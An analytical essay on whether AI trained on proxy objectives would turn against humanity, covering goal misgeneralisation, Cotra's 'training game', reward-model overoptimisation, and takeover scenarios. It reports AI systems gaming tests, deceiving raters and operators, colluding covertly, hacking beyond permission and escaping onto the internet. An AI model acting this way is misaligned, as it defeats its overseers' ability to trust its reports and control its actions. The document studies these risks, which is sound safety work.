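# Whether an AI trained on a proxy objective would turn against humanity, and whether anyone would survive

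## What is the argument, and what would "total" misalignment mean?

Modern AI systems learn from examples and scores, so their developers must train them on something that a computer or a paid rater can measure. This target is called a proxy objective because it stands in for what people want from the system, which can rarely be measured in full. One argument in AI safety, the field that studies how AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, holds that a capable enough system trained this way would end up with goals that conflict with human interests. It would then take resources and control to serve those goals, and would kill most or all people in the process. Some researchers consider this outcome close to certain, while others think the argument fails at an earlier step.

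Proxy objectives can cause trouble even without AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory whose control program maximizes productivity. The owner wants profit, and output tracks profit as long as people are buying bottles. When they stop, the program keeps making bottles, and the unsaleable stock can bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. The factory works as designed, but output was a good proxy for profit only in the conditions the owner had in mind.

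### How developers train a model

A current language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. Training automatically adjusts these weights to improve a score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes training in stages, and each stage has its own proxy.

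The first is pre-training, in which the developer runs an enormous collection of text and other data through the network over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Given a passage of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives one of 4.6. Reducing the average penalty over trillions of words teaches the network a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. But this training favours likely text, and a popular falsehood can be more likely than an obscure truth.

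Post-training turns the resulting "base model" into something people can use. Developers may first have it imitate sample answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters say which answers they prefer, and usually a second network learns to predict their preferences so that it can score far more answers than they could read. Some developers also write down their preferences as principles and have an AI system grade answers against them. In both cases, the proxy objective is a judge's approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

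Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater's judgment with a check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known one or whether a piece of code passes its tests. This makes it harder for a model to earn reward just by sounding good, but passing tests is still only a proxy for working software, and a model may find a way to pass them that defeats their purpose (reward hacking).

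Developers never write a goal into the network. They choose the data and the scores, and the weights are whatever the adjustment process happens to find. So knowing the proxy used in training doesn't establish what the finished system pursues, or whether it pursues anything.

### Goals, misalignment, superintelligence

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. For someone who takes a bitter medicine to get well, health is the final goal and taking the medicine is instrumental, so they would stop taking it if a better cure came along. A machine can have goals in this sense without consciousness or feeling, as long as it steers towards some outcome and changes its actions when obstacles come up.

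Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. Misalignment in this sense differs from misuse, where the system does what a malicious person asks, and from incompetence. It also differs from loss of control, since strong enough safeguards might keep a misaligned system under control. The term covers even trivial cases, so "total" misalignment must mean something much worse than these. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned.

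In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything, including original science, sound judgement and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it was good at only one thing. In his view, corporations and the scientific community don't qualify either, because they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and do many things worse than a single person.

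### From Wiener to the 2025 book

Wiener was writing when checkers (draughts) programs had just learned to beat the people who programmed them, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He worried that a fast machine that follows its instructions literally may finish acting before its operators understand what it is doing, so they should make sure in advance that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He applied this to war as well. A machine that learned strategy from war games, under scoring rules that did not match what the country wanted, might win on points at the cost of national survival. In these examples, a capable machine pursues a proxy and correction comes too late, but only because the machine is too fast, since it does nothing to protect its purpose.

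Bostrom's 2003 paper supplied the missing piece with the field's best-known example, a superintelligence whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The example was deliberately silly, to show that a very powerful mind could have a completely arbitrary aim. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named this idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis undercuts the hope that a machine would come to share human values just by being intelligent enough. However, it concerns only which minds are possible, and leaves open which goals a given method of training would produce. In the paperclip story, well-meaning programmers cause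 the disaster by designing the goal system badly. In today's version of the argument, the bad goal comes from training instead.

The starkest statement of that version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), which argues that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, every person on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the problem for over two decades, say they do not mean this as hyperbole. The claim is conditional, though. They think people can still prevent such a machine from being built, and they wrote the book to persuade them to do so.

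### The argument in seven steps

Put in order, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. Developers train AI systems on proxy objectives.
2. Training leaves some system with final goals other than the intended ones, for instance through goal misgeneralisation, where a goal that matched the intended one in training departs from it in new situations.
3. That system, or a successor with similar goals, becomes far more capable than people.
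4. Its goals favour taking resources and resisting shutdown, since both would help with almost any final goal (the claim known as instrumental convergence).
5. It succeeds, and people permanently lose control.
6. Most people die.
7. Everyone dies.

These steps are different kinds of claims. Step 1 describes what companies do now. Step 2 is about what learning processes produce, and experiments can test it, at least on present systems. Step 3 is a technological forecast. Step 4 depends on how single-mindedly an AI would pursue its goals, and step 5 on what defences it would meet. The last two depend on what the winner would then do with several billion people, and even writers who expect a takeover disagree about that. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this point most forcefully to extinction. It argues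 that because people live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, a process that wrecks global institutions would still need some further mechanism to reach the survivors.

If step 1 is granted and each of the remaining six steps has an 80 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. With 95 per cent at each step, it is about 74 per cent. These numbers are invented, and sceptics can easily misapply the method, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having already happened. A takeover looks far-fetched now, but much less so in a world that already contains a hostile superintelligence, so anyone who multiplies today's gut feelings will get too low an answer. The product also leaves out other ways AI could end in disaster, such as people misusing a perfectly obedient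 system.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight properties that might contribute to a loss of control, including reward hacking, self-preservation and strategic deception. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", but stress that this grade describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. Most of the signals came from artificial test settings, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, which is old for this field. The review bears mainly on steps 2 and 4, and we could learn little about steps 6 and 7 from any experiment on present systems.

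### Three senses of "total"

Well-known versions of the argument reach different conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about deaths. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, as Thorstad sets it out, doesn't require anyone to die. It has six premises: (1) by 2070 it will be feasible to build powerful, agentic AI; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people; (5) this will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) reconstructs the argument to look for holes in it. The crucial claim in that reconstruction is about the value of the AI's preferred outcomes, which would be "about as bad as an empty universe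 by human lights".

A total catastrophe might be the loss of nearly everything people value, the loss of all human control over the future, or the death of every person. The three could easily happen together, as they do in the paperclip story, but they don't have to.

*Value could be lost while people stay alive and in charge.* On the sincere but mistaken advice of their AI systems, people could vote to spend every resource within reach on something that turns out to be worthless, such as billions of machines running a simulation of happiness in which nobody feels anything. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes a related case, a "false utopia" that looks desirable to us now but in which things essential to human flourishing have disappeared for good.

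*Humanity could lose control while people stay alive and flourish.* An AI might take over every army and government, become impossible to remove, and then run the world rather well. People would raise families, do science, make music and live long lives, but none of their decisions could alter the course of civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint because people could be numerous and prosperous and still powerless. Anyone who prizes self-government would say that something valuable had been lost, but much else of value would remain.

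*Everyone dead, with no takeover and little value lost.* People who fully control their machines decide over some generations to have no more children. The last humans die of natural causes, leaving the world to digital successors who carry on the friendships, arts and inquiries their makers cared about. This separation is less clean than the other two, because extinction also ends human control. But control ends here only because no humans remain to exercise it, and some philosophers would deny that such a future is a catastrophe.

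Mixed outcomes are also possible. Suppose an AI seizes power, kills 95 per cent of humanity and leaves the rest alone on one continent. With a world population of eight billion, 400 million people would survive. Humanity would have lost control and suffered the largest death toll in history, but step 7 would still be false.

The usual vocabulary tends to hide these differences. Like most of the field, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "existential risk" for anything that either eliminates humanity or permanently prevents it from reaching its potential, so a probability of existential catastrophe is not the same as a probability of extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies "loss of control" to advanced AI systems that come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. A single program that nobody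 could delete, and that did little but copy itself from server to server, would arguably qualify even if people went on running everything else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Enough disruption to power, communications and government would leave nobody in charge.

### Who accepts the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares accept all seven steps, assuming someone builds the machine. Many prominent researchers take the danger seriously without accepting all of them. Thorstad lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among those who have voiced significant concern, and in 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and public figures signed a statement that named extinction as a risk. We can't infer from a signature which route to extinction the signer had in mind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,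 some experts find outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Critics reject different steps of the argument. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but denies that anyone has shown it would be severe enough to produce a bid for power over all humanity. Grace doubts, among other things, that small differences between an AI's values and human ones would have to be disastrous. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the US Defense Department's Joint AI Center, endorsed the 2025 book's call for guardrails but was sceptical that the present course leads to extinction. An online essay, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, rejects the book's near-certainty and estimates a 2.6 per cent chance that misaligned AI will kill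 or disempower everyone. The essay treats the first sense of "total" as more worrying than the third, and predicts that most of any lost value would be lost in ways that do not involve extinction.

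## How could training on a proxy give an AI goals its makers did not intend?

Step 2 of the argument, that training can leave a system with final goals nobody chose, rests on how little information training uses. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm calculates how a tiny change to each weight would have altered the chance of the actions that scored well, adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely, and repeats this many times. The calculation uses what the network did and how it scored, but no information about the network's goals.

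Two networks that act alike throughout training get the same scores, however much they differ inside. Suppose a company rewards a coding assistant whenever its programs pass a set of tests. An assistant could pass most of them because it aims to write working software, because it aims to get the tests to pass by any means, or because it favours a style of code that tends to pass. The company wanted working software, but the assistant's training record is consistent with all three. Assistants with these different aims would behave differently only in situations that training did not include, such as a job where the tests are faulty or the favoured style breaks something.

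*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this in general terms. Two settings of the same network's weights may both do well on the training data and still produce different behaviour on new data. Which one the developer ends up with depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on the network's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. The paper uses a deliberately minimal definition of a goal, under which a system has a goal in some setting if its behaviour there looks like competent pursuit of that goal, whether or not it represents the goal internally or wants anything. This makes the claim easy to test, but a goal in this sense may be little more than a habit, and the later steps of the argument require goals that can drive long-term plans.

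### Wrong targets and wrong lessons

Researchers call it misspecification when designers reward the wrong thing. In Thorstad's example, designers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and the agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. An AI can also learn an unintended goal when designers reward the right thing, a problem called goal misgeneralisation.

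Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the score distinguishes the two kinds of failure. The agent with the bucket scores well despite behaving badly, whereas a system whose goal has misgeneralised does badly even by its designers' own measure.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent of this second sort. It moved around a simulated 3D world and earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which it did not know at the start. During training, a bot that knew the order went ahead of it, and the agent learned to follow the bot, although following itself was never rewarded. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own reward. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view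 upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal scored worse than doing nothing or moving at random, which usually earns 0 or 1 in this game.

Language models can make the same kind of mistake. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples in which it had to ask the user for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" Their instructions told it to give the answer once it knew all the values, but in every example a question came before the answer.

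### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues produced a clearer case with a video game that researchers still use to study the problem. An agent explores a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up keys by touching them and opens chests the same way, using up one key per chest. The agent earns reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Each key opens only one chest, so with 4 keys and 8 chests an agent can open at most 4 chests, and every key is worth a reward. Collecting every key is then an excellent policy, provided the agent also visits some chests along the way. For the test, the researchers reversed the ratio. With 8 keys and 4 chests, the agent can still open only 4 chests, so half the keys are useless.

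The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys in its inventory display in the corner of the screen. Keys had been an instrumental goal in training, but the agent now pursued them for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to pursue keys more easily because they gave it a target more often than chests did.

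The same team found that the problem can be easy to fix. In another game, CoinRun, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates keys-and-chests levels by whether they would reveal that an agent had learned the wrong goal. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake acts much like one that values only opening chests, but with 10 keys and 3 chests it makes long detours for extra keys.

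This remedy requires designers to know which rival goal to rule out and to be able to build a situation that exposes it. Moving a coin is easy, but designers can't safely test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to overthrow humanity.

### Rewarding the appearance of good work

Cotra (2022) raised that last difficulty in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, arguing that human feedback has a flaw that more feedback doesn't remove. She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, largely with rewards based on human judgement, until it can do frontier science. A model that capable would understand a good deal about its own training, including what its raters believe and where they go wrong. Wherever they are mistaken, an honest answer earns less reward than the answer they expect. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex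 in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by not saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. The best-scoring strategy is therefore to do whatever looks best to the raters, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". This usually means doing good work but occasionally means misleading people.

The company can hire more careful raters, punish the lies it catches, and build tests that tempt Alex to cheat. Cotra expects these measures to remove nearly all the bad behaviour that people can detect. But they also change the highest-scoring strategy from deceiving people to deceiving them only when they won't find out. Simple honesty could score as well as this strategy if the company removed every situation in which deception would raise Alex's score, but it could never score better.

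Alex's final goal is uncertain. It might want reward itself, or some mixture of things that its early training encouraged, such as finishing tasks quickly or finding out how things work. It might even want to help people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips, because a drive to help would have earned reward early on, before Alex understood its situation. But if a helpful Alex insisted on honesty, it would keep losing reward, and training would keep pushing it to change. To keep its goal, it would have to act exactly as an Alex with worse goals would, so the company couldn't tell from its good record which Alex it had built.

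Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if companies race ahead, if this kind of training produces systems powerful enough to take over, and if the companies take only basic precautions. She adopted the assumptions about racing and precautions to isolate the problem, not because she claimed they were true. The weakest part of her case is the inference that training will find the strategy that would score best. If raters make scattered mistakes, a network might learn to be honest in general, with a few local exceptions such as flattering people about their politics. Cotra replies that it would be risky to assume that training is powerful enough to create a superhuman scientist but too weak to find a strategy that earns more reward. Current models do sometimes exploit their graders, but that could reflect either a general strategy or a collection of local tricks.

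### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares support this step with an analogy. Natural selection in effect trained our ancestors on one measure, how well they passed on their genes. They evolved cravings that tended to help them do so in their surroundings, rather than a desire to pass on genes. One craving was for sweet food, which was a good source of energy. Once people could make whatever food they liked, they satisfied this craving with ice cream, and later with sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Nobody could have predicted sucralose from the original measure alone, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's mature goals to be just as hard to predict from its training. According to Langosco and colleagues, researchers were already discussing the analogy in 2016.

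The analogy between training and natural selection holds in an important respect, because both select for results regardless of the motives behind them. Natural selection produced intelligent agents whose final goals differ from reproductive fitness, and the gap widened once those agents could remake their surroundings, as a superintelligence could.

The analogy with evolution breaks down in other respects. Selection acts on genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning, whereas training adjusts a network's connections directly. Selection couldn't prepare people for supermarkets, but developers can anticipate some new situations and train for them, as the CoinRun result shows. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't make them want it. A language model, however, has already learned from a vast amount of writing about honesty and kindness before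 anyone starts to reward it.

Natural selection also gave most people compassion, which they extend to strangers who could never help their genes. An online essay, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, describes an all-powerful being that offers to buy someone's spouse a bubble tea in exchange for vaporising a distant planet of happy, peaceful aliens. Most people would refuse, even though no one would ever find out. The essay's explanation is that the human brain's reward depends partly on what a person is thinking, so just thinking about the aliens' suffering hurts. An AI whose reward depends only on its visible behaviour would get no such penalty for an undetected crime. If this explanation is right, the analogy with evolution gives us reason to expect strange goals from training, but not human kindness, unless developers can reproduce whatever causes it. Evolution is a single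 case, though, so we can't estimate from it how often training goes wrong.

### Does reward become the goal?

A system trained on reward need not want reward, as the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Training uses reward to strengthen whatever computations came before it, and the resulting system need not represent reward at all. Even a person who knows that an experience would be rewarding may avoid it. The essay on over-sculpting gives the example of someone who has always avoided cigarettes because smoking would create a new desire.

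The CoinRun agent fits Turner's account. Its training algorithm builds one part that chooses moves and another that predicts reward. Langosco and colleagues found that neither part had learned to value the coin. The predictor gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the part that chose moves had learned a cruder habit of going right. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went straight through all 114 times it got there, leaving behind the spot the predictor rated highest.

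Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a related point about machine learning in general. Let L be the average penalty a model would receive across all the situations it will really meet. The gap in L between the trained model and the best possible one is a sum of three errors:

L(trained) − L(best) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

The optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best weights, the estimation error because the training data are only a sample of the world, and the approximation error because the network has a limited size. In practice all three are above zero, so a trained model almost never fully satisfies its objective. This doesn't mean that the model has acquired a different goal, since an image classifier that mislabels one photograph in a million also falls short of its objective. The estimation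 error matters most for goals, because a limited sample can support several goals equally well, as the training mazes did.

If Turner is right, we have less reason to fear an AI obsessed with its own reward counter. But his argument gives us no reason to expect the intended goal instead, since training may strengthen some other goal. An AI may also come to want reward more as training continues. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that in a future AI with a brain-like design, continued learning would make the system's desires match the reward more and more closely, including its loopholes. An AI rewarded for good feedback might then kidnap people's families to get it. Freezing the desires early would avoid this, but they would then depend on the order of the AI's experiences and become unclear once its understanding of the world changed. It is uncertain how far this applies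 to language models, which developers build and train differently.

### Understanding values and acting on them

Thorstad objects that we can learn little from toy agents about systems that understand language. In a story by Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone alive tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with this sole aim, and asked whether it would do the same. It answered no, because its purpose would be to save lives and end suffering. It also rejected the idea of hoarding keys, because the game gave points for chests.

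Thorstad thinks broader experience narrows the range of possible misgeneralisations, much as it does in people. He also thinks no known example comes close to the kind of system the argument requires, which would either care far too little about disempowering people or value something else enough to outweigh their disempowerment.

His objection works well against stories in which a machine destroys us through a misunderstanding, because a system clever enough to be dangerous would know what people meant. However, a system can understand a value without being motivated by it, just as a con artist can understand what a victim wants. Alex can deceive its raters because it understands them. GPT-4o's answer is the one its developers would have rewarded, so we would expect it both from a model with good values and from a model that had merely learned what to say. The exchange also tested only what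 the model said, since the model had no means of infecting anyone.

This reply shows only that understanding could come without motivation, and Thorstad can fairly ask why we should expect that to happen. Pre-training gives a model detailed ideas of honesty and helpfulness, and later training may build on those most easily. Cotra answers that honesty sometimes reduces reward. Much then depends on how often it does, and on whether a small but repeated penalty is enough to teach a general strategy of deception.

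### Training by imitation

Developers could avoid rewarding results altogether by training a system only to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained this way would probably not cause extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would let everyone die. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, which an advanced imitator should not be. Cohen and Hutter also answer six counterarguments, most of which suppose that a subroutine inside the imitator could take control of its behaviour to pursue goals of its own.

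A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their paper objected that nobody has controlled humanity because nobody has been able to, and that we have no evidence of what people would do with that ability. The objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction, since most tyrants want people to rule over.

Pre-training resembles imitation, so the argument is somewhat reassuring about base models, but much less so about finished products. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They consider those planners a serious extinction risk and want regulators to restrict them without burdening imitators. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks moves a model some way from the imitator towards the planner.

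### Written principles

Leading companies now also train models on written accounts of how they should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Joe Carlsmith, one of its two lead authors, also made the argument for catastrophe that Thorstad criticises. In the document, Anthropic favours good values and judgement over strict rules. One reason it gives bears directly on misgeneralisation, since it holds that a model needs to understand why its makers want certain behaviour to apply broad principles in new situations.

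OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values in October 2026. The company says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage criticising a model that "follows instructions only literally, or optimizes for immediate approval". The first fault is that of Wiener's bottle factory, and the second is close to that of Cotra's Alex. The passage also warns against a model that privately decides what people "really" want.

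OpenAI and Anthropic have slightly different targets. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that benefiting humanity is its own goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic puts more weight on Claude's own character.

These documents are far richer targets than a set of tests or a rater's thumbs-up, but they do not get rid of the proxy. Before a document can affect a network's weights, someone has to turn it into text for the network to predict or into grades, which still measure a judge's approval. OpenAI acknowledges in the March document that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. This is goal misgeneralisation, though the document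 doesn't use that term. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was still saying in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Some evidence suggests that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour helps. Anthropic tests its models by having them act as agents in ethical dilemmas, where they can use their tools to do harm. It trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios made to resemble these tests, and the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than later models. Anthropic then tried training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma. The rate of misbehaviour in the agent tests still fell to zero, even though Claude had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own in these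 conversations. Anthropic concluded that examples of good behaviour are often insufficient, and that combining them with the principles behind the behaviour seems to work best.

This result counts against the idea that a model's moral understanding is separate from its behaviour, because practice in giving advice changed what the model did. It also suggests that a change in situation does not always move a model's goals far from the intended ones. But a model that was playing the training game would also aim for a score of zero on this test. To distinguish such a model from one with the intended goals, researchers would need evidence it could not anticipate, either from inside the network or from situations it did not recognise as tests.

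## What goals have current models picked up from flawed training?

The best-measured effect of a flawed proxy is that optimising a model against it too hard makes the model's work worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive for their experiment, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" model, a network with 6 billion weights. They defined an answer's true quality as the score the gold model gave it. They then trained other networks, most of them far smaller, to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer. They optimised a language model against one of these proxies at a time and tracked the gold score.

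In one of their methods, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more optimisation. Let d be the distance between the optimised model and the original (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). True quality R, measured from the original model's level, followed this formula:

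R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α reflects how much real improvement the proxy delivers at first, and β how quickly its flaws erode that improvement. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2 and all the improvement is gone by d = 4, although the proxy score has kept rising. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different formula with the same rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same pattern when they trained on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

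Ordinary random error in the proxy would not produce this curve. If the proxy were the true score plus well-behaved noise, true quality would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. So either the noise was unusual, or the optimisation was finding answers that the proxy systematically overrated. Proxies that were larger or trained on more data gave better results. A bigger language model gained less from the optimisation, but it exploited the proxy no more than a smaller one did.

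That last finding is mildly reassuring about scale, though both language models were tiny by today's standards and only wrote single answers. The experiment also can't show whether a model had acquired a goal, since a model can drift towards overrated answers without having one. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold score, but the developers of a system whose work nobody can judge would not know when to stop optimizing.

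### Cheating on tests

Current models also work as agents that run code and use tools for hours, which gives them many more ways to earn a score. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 wrote a program that took the correct answer from the scoring software, returned it, and disabled the step that measured its running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

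How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on a large set of software tasks, but in every run on one AI research task. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the research tasks overall, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program there. METR also varied the instructions on one task, with 20 runs for each wording. Under the original wording, o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs. It did so in 16 when told not to cheat, in 19 when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended, and in 14 when told that Alzheimer's researchers would use the results and asked not to take shortcuts. These differences may be chance, but none of the wordings came close to stopping the cheating. Human experts had a financial incentive to score well on METR's tasks, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

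So o3 could recognise what people wanted and still do something else, a possibility that Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o could not test. METR did not reward o3 for cheating in its tests, and therefore takes the cheating as evidence of what earlier training had reinforced.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, under terms that let the companies redact material or withdraw silently. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article, 16 per cent of the successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents overreached, deceived their operators, or both. One agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem and then widened its stated margin of error so that its result wouldn't look suspiciously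 precise. These incidents are a collection of known cases, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

Models now cheat on tests often enough to make measurements of their ability unreliable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either number reliable.

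Rogero (2026) collects more figures in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of a test in which models recreate a program without seeing its source code. On coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly, Opus 4.6 cheated 45 per cent of the time and the later Claude Mythos Preview 37.5 per cent, according to the online digest *Reward Hacking*. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rate to 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 20 per cent for Mythos Preview.

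Most of these tests are unusually hard or tempting, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The research group Transluce judged that nearly 2 per cent of one set of real coding sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cheating, such as lying about success or weakening a review process. Anthropic reports misaligned incidents in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored from Claude Mythos 5.1, and says they were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any independent goal. The two figures use different units and definitions, so they don't conflict.

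The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. According to Rogero, the models had already been exploiting an internal OpenAI software system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet.

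OpenAI then built new tests for its next major model, released in September. In one, the models faced extremely hard hacking problems while an easier target, which they had no permission to attack, sat in the equipment around the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the off-limits target | 55.4% | 0% |
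| Looked for a way round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misalignment flag in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the warning and reviewer tests after it had finished training Astra, and says it made no training environments aimed at the test with the off-limits target, so the improvement can't simply come from practice on these tests. But it didn't carry over to every similar situation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra went outside the scope of the challenge. In some runs it offered malicious code to an open-source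 project or invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, Astra went outside the scope in 2 of 500 runs.

These rates show no consistent trend that we could extend to much stronger systems. Rogero cites one comparison in which more capable models cheated more, except for OpenAI's. A second found the same, except for Anthropic's, and a third found that more capable models cheated less. Models that behave well on standard tasks may also start cheating again on harder versions.

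### Does a narrow fault spread?

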